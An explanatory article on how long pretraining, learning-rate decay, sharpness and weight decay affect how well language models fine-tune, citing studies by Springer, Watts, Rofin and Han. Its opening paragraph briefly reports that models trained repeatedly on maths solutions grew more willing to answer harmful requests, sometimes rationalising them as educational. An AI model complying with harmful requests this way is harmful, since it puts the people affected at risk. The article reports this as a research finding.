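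The quality of the examples and the model's ability also matter. Eight passes over good mathematics solutions raised the coding score of Qwen3-14B from 37.5% to 55.1%, while a set with poor solutions lowered it to 20.4%. The smaller Qwen3-8B gained only 2 points on coding from the good solutions.

Repeated passes over the same data can improve one behaviour while damaging another. Ren and colleagues' models became better at reasoning but also complied more often with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes. Safety declined much more when the training solutions included long reasoning than when they contained only a summary and an answer, although both sets covered only mathematics.

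## Long pretraining and the cost of later fine-tuning

The base model (the model as it stands after pretraining) keeps improving as it trains on more text, but past a certain point, more pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) called this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They call the amount of pretraining text at which the decline begins the inflection point.

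### A better base model and a worse fine-tuned one

The main evidence comes from OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights whose developers published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Springer and colleagues took six of these, the first after 41 billion tokens and the last after 3.09 trillion, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. For each checkpoint they tried seven learning rates and kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges the answers. They averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs.

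Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as it was pretrained on more text. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and replies, the last checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the checkpoint from 2.35 trillion tokens, and over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. It performed about as well as the checkpoint from 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining had brought no gain that survived fine-tuning.

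The pattern was less uniform when the team fine-tuned the checkpoints to work with images. Scores on image tasks kept rising with longer pretraining, but on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the longest-trained model again scored lower than less-trained ones.

This problem differs from overfitting because the base model was still improving on questions it had not trained on, and small models in the same study also kept improving on held-out web text. A developer who watched only the base model's scores would see no reason to stop training, because the weakness appears only once the weights change.

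The evidence for the decline in OLMo-1B comes from the last of six checkpoints, all from a single pretraining run. The best checkpoint was at 2.35 trillion tokens, and the ones before and after it were at 1.87 and 3.09 trillion, so the inflection point could lie anywhere between those two. Springer and colleagues also found no decline in an OLMo model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

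### Sharpness and the size of the change

Why would a better model suffer more from the same fine-tuning? Let δ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. The loss on pretraining text afterwards is then approximately

base loss + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. The full approximation also has a term for the gradient, but after long pretraining the average gradient is small. With a single weight, the second term is half the curvature multiplied by the square of the change.

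Sharpness is how fast the loss rises when the weights move slightly from where training left them, and it depends on the direction of the move. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures it in the direction of fine-tuning, as δᵀHδ divided by the squared length of δ, where δ is the change in the weights and H is the Hessian of the loss. The rise in loss from fine-tuning is then half the sharpness times the squared distance the weights move. Other researchers use the curvature in the steepest direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of H.

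Suppose that longer pretraining lowers the base loss from 3.00 to 2.95 but raises the sharpness from 10 to 24. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by 0.1, the penalty is 0.12 instead of 0.05, and the total loss is 3.07 instead of 3.05. The table shows the totals for other distances.

| Distance moved in fine-tuning | Loss after shorter pretraining | Loss after longer pretraining |
|---|---|---|
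| 0 | 3.00 | 2.95 |
| 0.05 | 3.01 | 2.98 |
| 0.10 | 3.05 | 3.07 |
| 0.15 | 3.11 | 3.22 |

Longer pretraining helps here as long as fine-tuning moves the weights by less than about 0.085. A lower learning rate in fine-tuning would keep this change small, but the model might then not learn the new task well enough.

The approximation is reliable only for small changes. For larger ones, Springer and colleagues found that the actual loss was substantially higher than the formula predicts. In models fine-tuned on computer code, Watts and colleagues usually found that it was lower than predicted. Both teams ran this check on models with well under 100 million weights, but they used different models, training text and fine-tuning data. The formula therefore explains well why the decline can happen, but it does not reliably predict when it will.

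### Separate runs with matched schedules

The published OLMo-1B checkpoints have a serious confound. The learning rate fell during the run, so later checkpoints had both seen more text and reached a lower rate. To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues trained separate models from scratch, with 15, 30 or 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Each model had its own cosine schedule that lowered the rate to zero by the end of training.

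They first added random noise to the weights of each finished model. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. As pretraining text increased, the loss after adding noise fell at first and then rose. With more noise, the rise began at a smaller amount of pretraining text.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. The distance between the base and fine-tuned weights was roughly proportional to the learning rate and hardly depended on the length of pretraining. The weights of the longer-trained models had not moved further, so those models must have been more sensitive to changes of the same size.

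When Springer and colleagues chose a learning rate for each of the models with 30 million weights, as developers do in practice, the decline was less widespread. Long pretraining eventually raised the loss on the new task for two of the six fine-tuning data sets, and the loss on web text for four. One data set showed neither effect. The researchers suggest that the outcome depends on how the best learning rate for fine-tuning changes as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the smaller steps make up for the model's greater sensitivity. If it falls slowly, the model may keep improving on the new task while forgetting more of what it knew. If it stays the same, the model does worse on the new task and also forgets more.

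They also proved that the decline can happen in a simple network with two linear layers, which learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If noise with variance γ² then disturbs the weights, and each layer is a matrix with d rows and d columns, the same feature adds 2dγ²σ to the loss. The net effect of learning it is

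2dγ²σ − σ²

which is harmful when σ is below 2dγ². Suppose 2dγ² is 0.1. A feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and costs only 0.1, while one of strength 0.05 lowers it by 0.0025 and costs 0.005. Late in training only weak features remain, so each new one makes the disturbed network worse even though it makes the undisturbed network better.

Springer and colleagues proved a similar result for fine-tuning on a task that differs enough from pretraining. Penalizing the network for moving away from its pretrained weights delayed the decline but made the network worse at the new task. The proof can't be used to find the inflection point for a language model, because language models aren't linear and nobody can list their features by strength. But it shows that the decline can occur without unusual data or faulty training.

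### Small and large steps in fine-tuning

How far the weights move depends on the fine-tuning learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) studied what else that rate changes. They fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at a range of rates. A model fine-tuned at a low rate might forget less only because it has learned less, so they compared the models at equal training loss on the new data.

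At equal loss, the models with higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Their internal representations had also turned further away from the base model's.

Rofin and colleagues traced the difference to individual steps. For each of the first 100 steps, they measured how the loss and the representations would have changed if the step had been shorter. Doubling the length of a step roughly doubled the change in the representations but less than doubled the fall in the loss. A run with large steps therefore changes the model more for the same progress on the new data. Starting from a later checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

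The same thing happened in a toy network whose pretraining and fine-tuning tasks shared only some of their features. Large fine-tuning steps erased many of the features used only in pretraining, and small steps erased fewer.

They advise using the lowest rate that does not reduce performance on the fine-tuning task. They can't say how low that is, because they compared losses on the training examples and did not study how well the models followed new instructions.

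### More text, or a lower learning rate?

Rofin and colleagues attribute catastrophic overtraining to the decay of the learning rate during pretraining, not to the amount of text alone. Their argument starts from a limit on the sharpness, or curvature, of the minima where training can settle. When a loss has curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh. If h is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore raises the limit on curvature from 20 to 200.

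Earlier research found that when a network trains on the whole data set at every step, sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Lowering the learning rate raises this limit and lets the weights move into sharper regions. Language models train on batches with optimizers that adapt the size of each step, so the exact limit may not apply to them.

Rofin and colleagues measured sharpness in published checkpoints of five language models by adding noise to the weights and recording how much the predictions changed. Two of these, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), were trained at a constant learning rate for a long stretch before the rate was lowered. Sharpness stayed flat during that stretch and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

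This is good evidence that more text alone doesn't make a model sharper. It is weaker evidence that the decay itself makes it sharper, because many developers also change the data mixture near the end of pretraining. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established causality.

Watts and colleagues trained models with 60 million weights on the same 192 billion tokens, keeping the learning rate constant at first and then decaying it over periods of different lengths. The best base model came from a decay over the last 20% of training. But after fine-tuning on code, the best balance between learning and forgetting came from a decay over only the last 5%, the shortest they tried. Since the amount of text was the same, the learning rate schedule must matter.

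The amount of text could matter as well. In Springer and colleagues' separate runs, the learning rate always ended at zero, yet models trained on more text were more sensitive, so a difference in the final rate can't be the cause. But a longer cosine schedule stretches the same curve over more steps, so a run on 128 billion tokens takes 32 times as many steps below any given learning rate as a run on 4 billion. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of more text from that of more time at low rates. The most likely reading of all three studies is that decay lets the weights become sharp and that more steps at a low rate make them sharper.

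A cleaner test would keep the learning rate constant in one long pretraining run, branch off at several points, and lower the rate to the same final value over the same number of steps in each branch. If the later branches still forgot more after fine-tuning, the amount of pretraining text would matter independently of the learning rate.

If decay is the main cause, that would explain why the models pretrained without it did better after fine-tuning. Keeping the learning rate higher would also give good data placed last more influence, but it usually raises the base model's loss.

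### Training for flatness

Developers can also reduce sharpness directly. Watts and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an existing method that changes how each step is calculated. The optimizer first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It calculates the gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient to them. To a first approximation, this minimises

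loss + ρ × length of the gradient

The gradient at a given distance from a minimum is larger where the loss is sharper, so the extra term pushes training towards flatter regions. Each step requires two gradient calculations, which roughly doubles the training compute.

The team pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights on up to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on five data sets. For the 60-million-weight models pretrained on the most text, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining but by only 0.1 after pretraining with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), when both had the same loss on the new data. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models were no better than the others, and some were slightly worse.

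SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining text. It was smallest for the instruction dataset Tülu-3, which Watts and colleagues think is closer to the pretraining text than the other datasets are. SAM models forgot less even than ordinary models with the same base loss. This makes it unlikely that SAM helped only because it trains more slowly, which could have the same effect as a shorter pretraining run.

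A higher peak learning rate in pretraining also reduced forgetting, without extra computation. Forgetting continued to fall as the peak rate rose above the one that gave the best base model. Both SAM and higher peak rates lowered the sharpness in the direction of fine-tuning, as the explanation requires.

SAM takes less compute if developers use it only while the learning rate is falling. Watts and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They continued its pretraining for 50 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate, once using SAM and once using AdamW. They then changed both models in several ways and measured how far the average benchmark score dropped.

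| Later change | Smaller drop with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | no improvement |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 40% |

The percentages are shares of the drop, not benchmark points. Before these changes, the SAM model scored 42.9 and the other 43.2, a difference of only 0.3 points. The comparison uses just one pretrained model for each method, and Watts and colleagues don't know why SAM didn't help with the music data, which had shown some of the largest gains in the small models.

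### Stronger weight decay

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied another pretraining setting, the strength of weight decay, which developers of language models commonly set to 0.1. They pretrained models that differed only in this strength, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. By plasticity they mean how well a model does on a new task after fine-tuning on it. The table gives the best of the strengths they tried, first for the base model's loss and then for average scores on the six tasks that require written-out reasoning.

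| Model design and weights | Tokens per weight | Best for base model | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last row is the most relevant to long pretraining. With a strength of 0.1, this model reached a validation loss of 2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0. Yet both stronger settings led to noticeably better scores on the reasoning tasks, so a developer who chose the setting by validation loss would have picked the model that adapted less well.

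This comparison is less reliable than the others in the study. Han and colleagues tried only four strengths of weight decay for the longer runs, and they took the model with a weight decay of 0.1 from an earlier project, so it may differ in other ways. The results for shorter pretraining are more reliable. The team fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on two of the reasoning data sets in 216 runs, using many combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Stronger weight decay in pretraining consistently led to better scores.

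Why this helps is uncertain. In models with stronger weight decay, a simple classifier could more easily identify the topic or sentiment of a text from the activations, and the matrices that control attention had a simpler structure. The gap between training and validation loss was also smaller. This smaller gap fits the formula for AdamW given earlier, in which stronger weight decay makes older updates fade faster, so less remains of particular training examples. Han and colleagues point out that all three findings are correlations, and any of them could be a side effect.

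Models that adapted better to a new task sometimes lost more of their earlier performance during fine-tuning, although they also tended to end up with higher scores on the old tests. Weight decay may therefore help a model adapt without reducing the forgetting that Springer and colleagues and Watts and colleagues measured.

### What this means for larger models

The clearest decline in an existing language model is still the one in OLMo-1B. It began at around 2,500 tokens per weight, while the OLMo model with 7 billion weights had been trained on only about 430 per weight at 3 trillion tokens. If this ratio determined the inflection point, the larger model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues mention that Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight, which is not far below the OLMo-1B figure. But no experiment has shown that the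 ratio determines the inflection point, which also depends on the learning-rate schedule and on how much fine-tuning changes the weights.

Apertus shows that a model with 8 billion weights also becomes sharper as its learning rate falls. Greater sharpness doesn't necessarily make the fine-tuned model worse, because the improvement in the base model may exceed the added penalty, as it did for small moves in the example. Han and colleagues likewise caution that for very large models, or very long pretraining, a lower base loss may matter more than better adaptability.

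The risk is probably greatest for small models that developers train for a very long time because the models are cheap to run. All four studies tested supervised fine-tuning, but chatbots often also go through reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, as some of the studies cited earlier found, it should also cause a smaller penalty.

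Developers who have saved checkpoints can check their own models for this problem by fine-tuning several late ones in the same way and comparing the results. They should choose the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each checkpoint, since a single rate could make the later ones look worse than they would at a better-suited rate. If the last checkpoint still does worse, developers could test whether the learning-rate schedule is the cause by training a second set of branches with a shorter decay, which would take a small fraction of the compute of another pretraining run.
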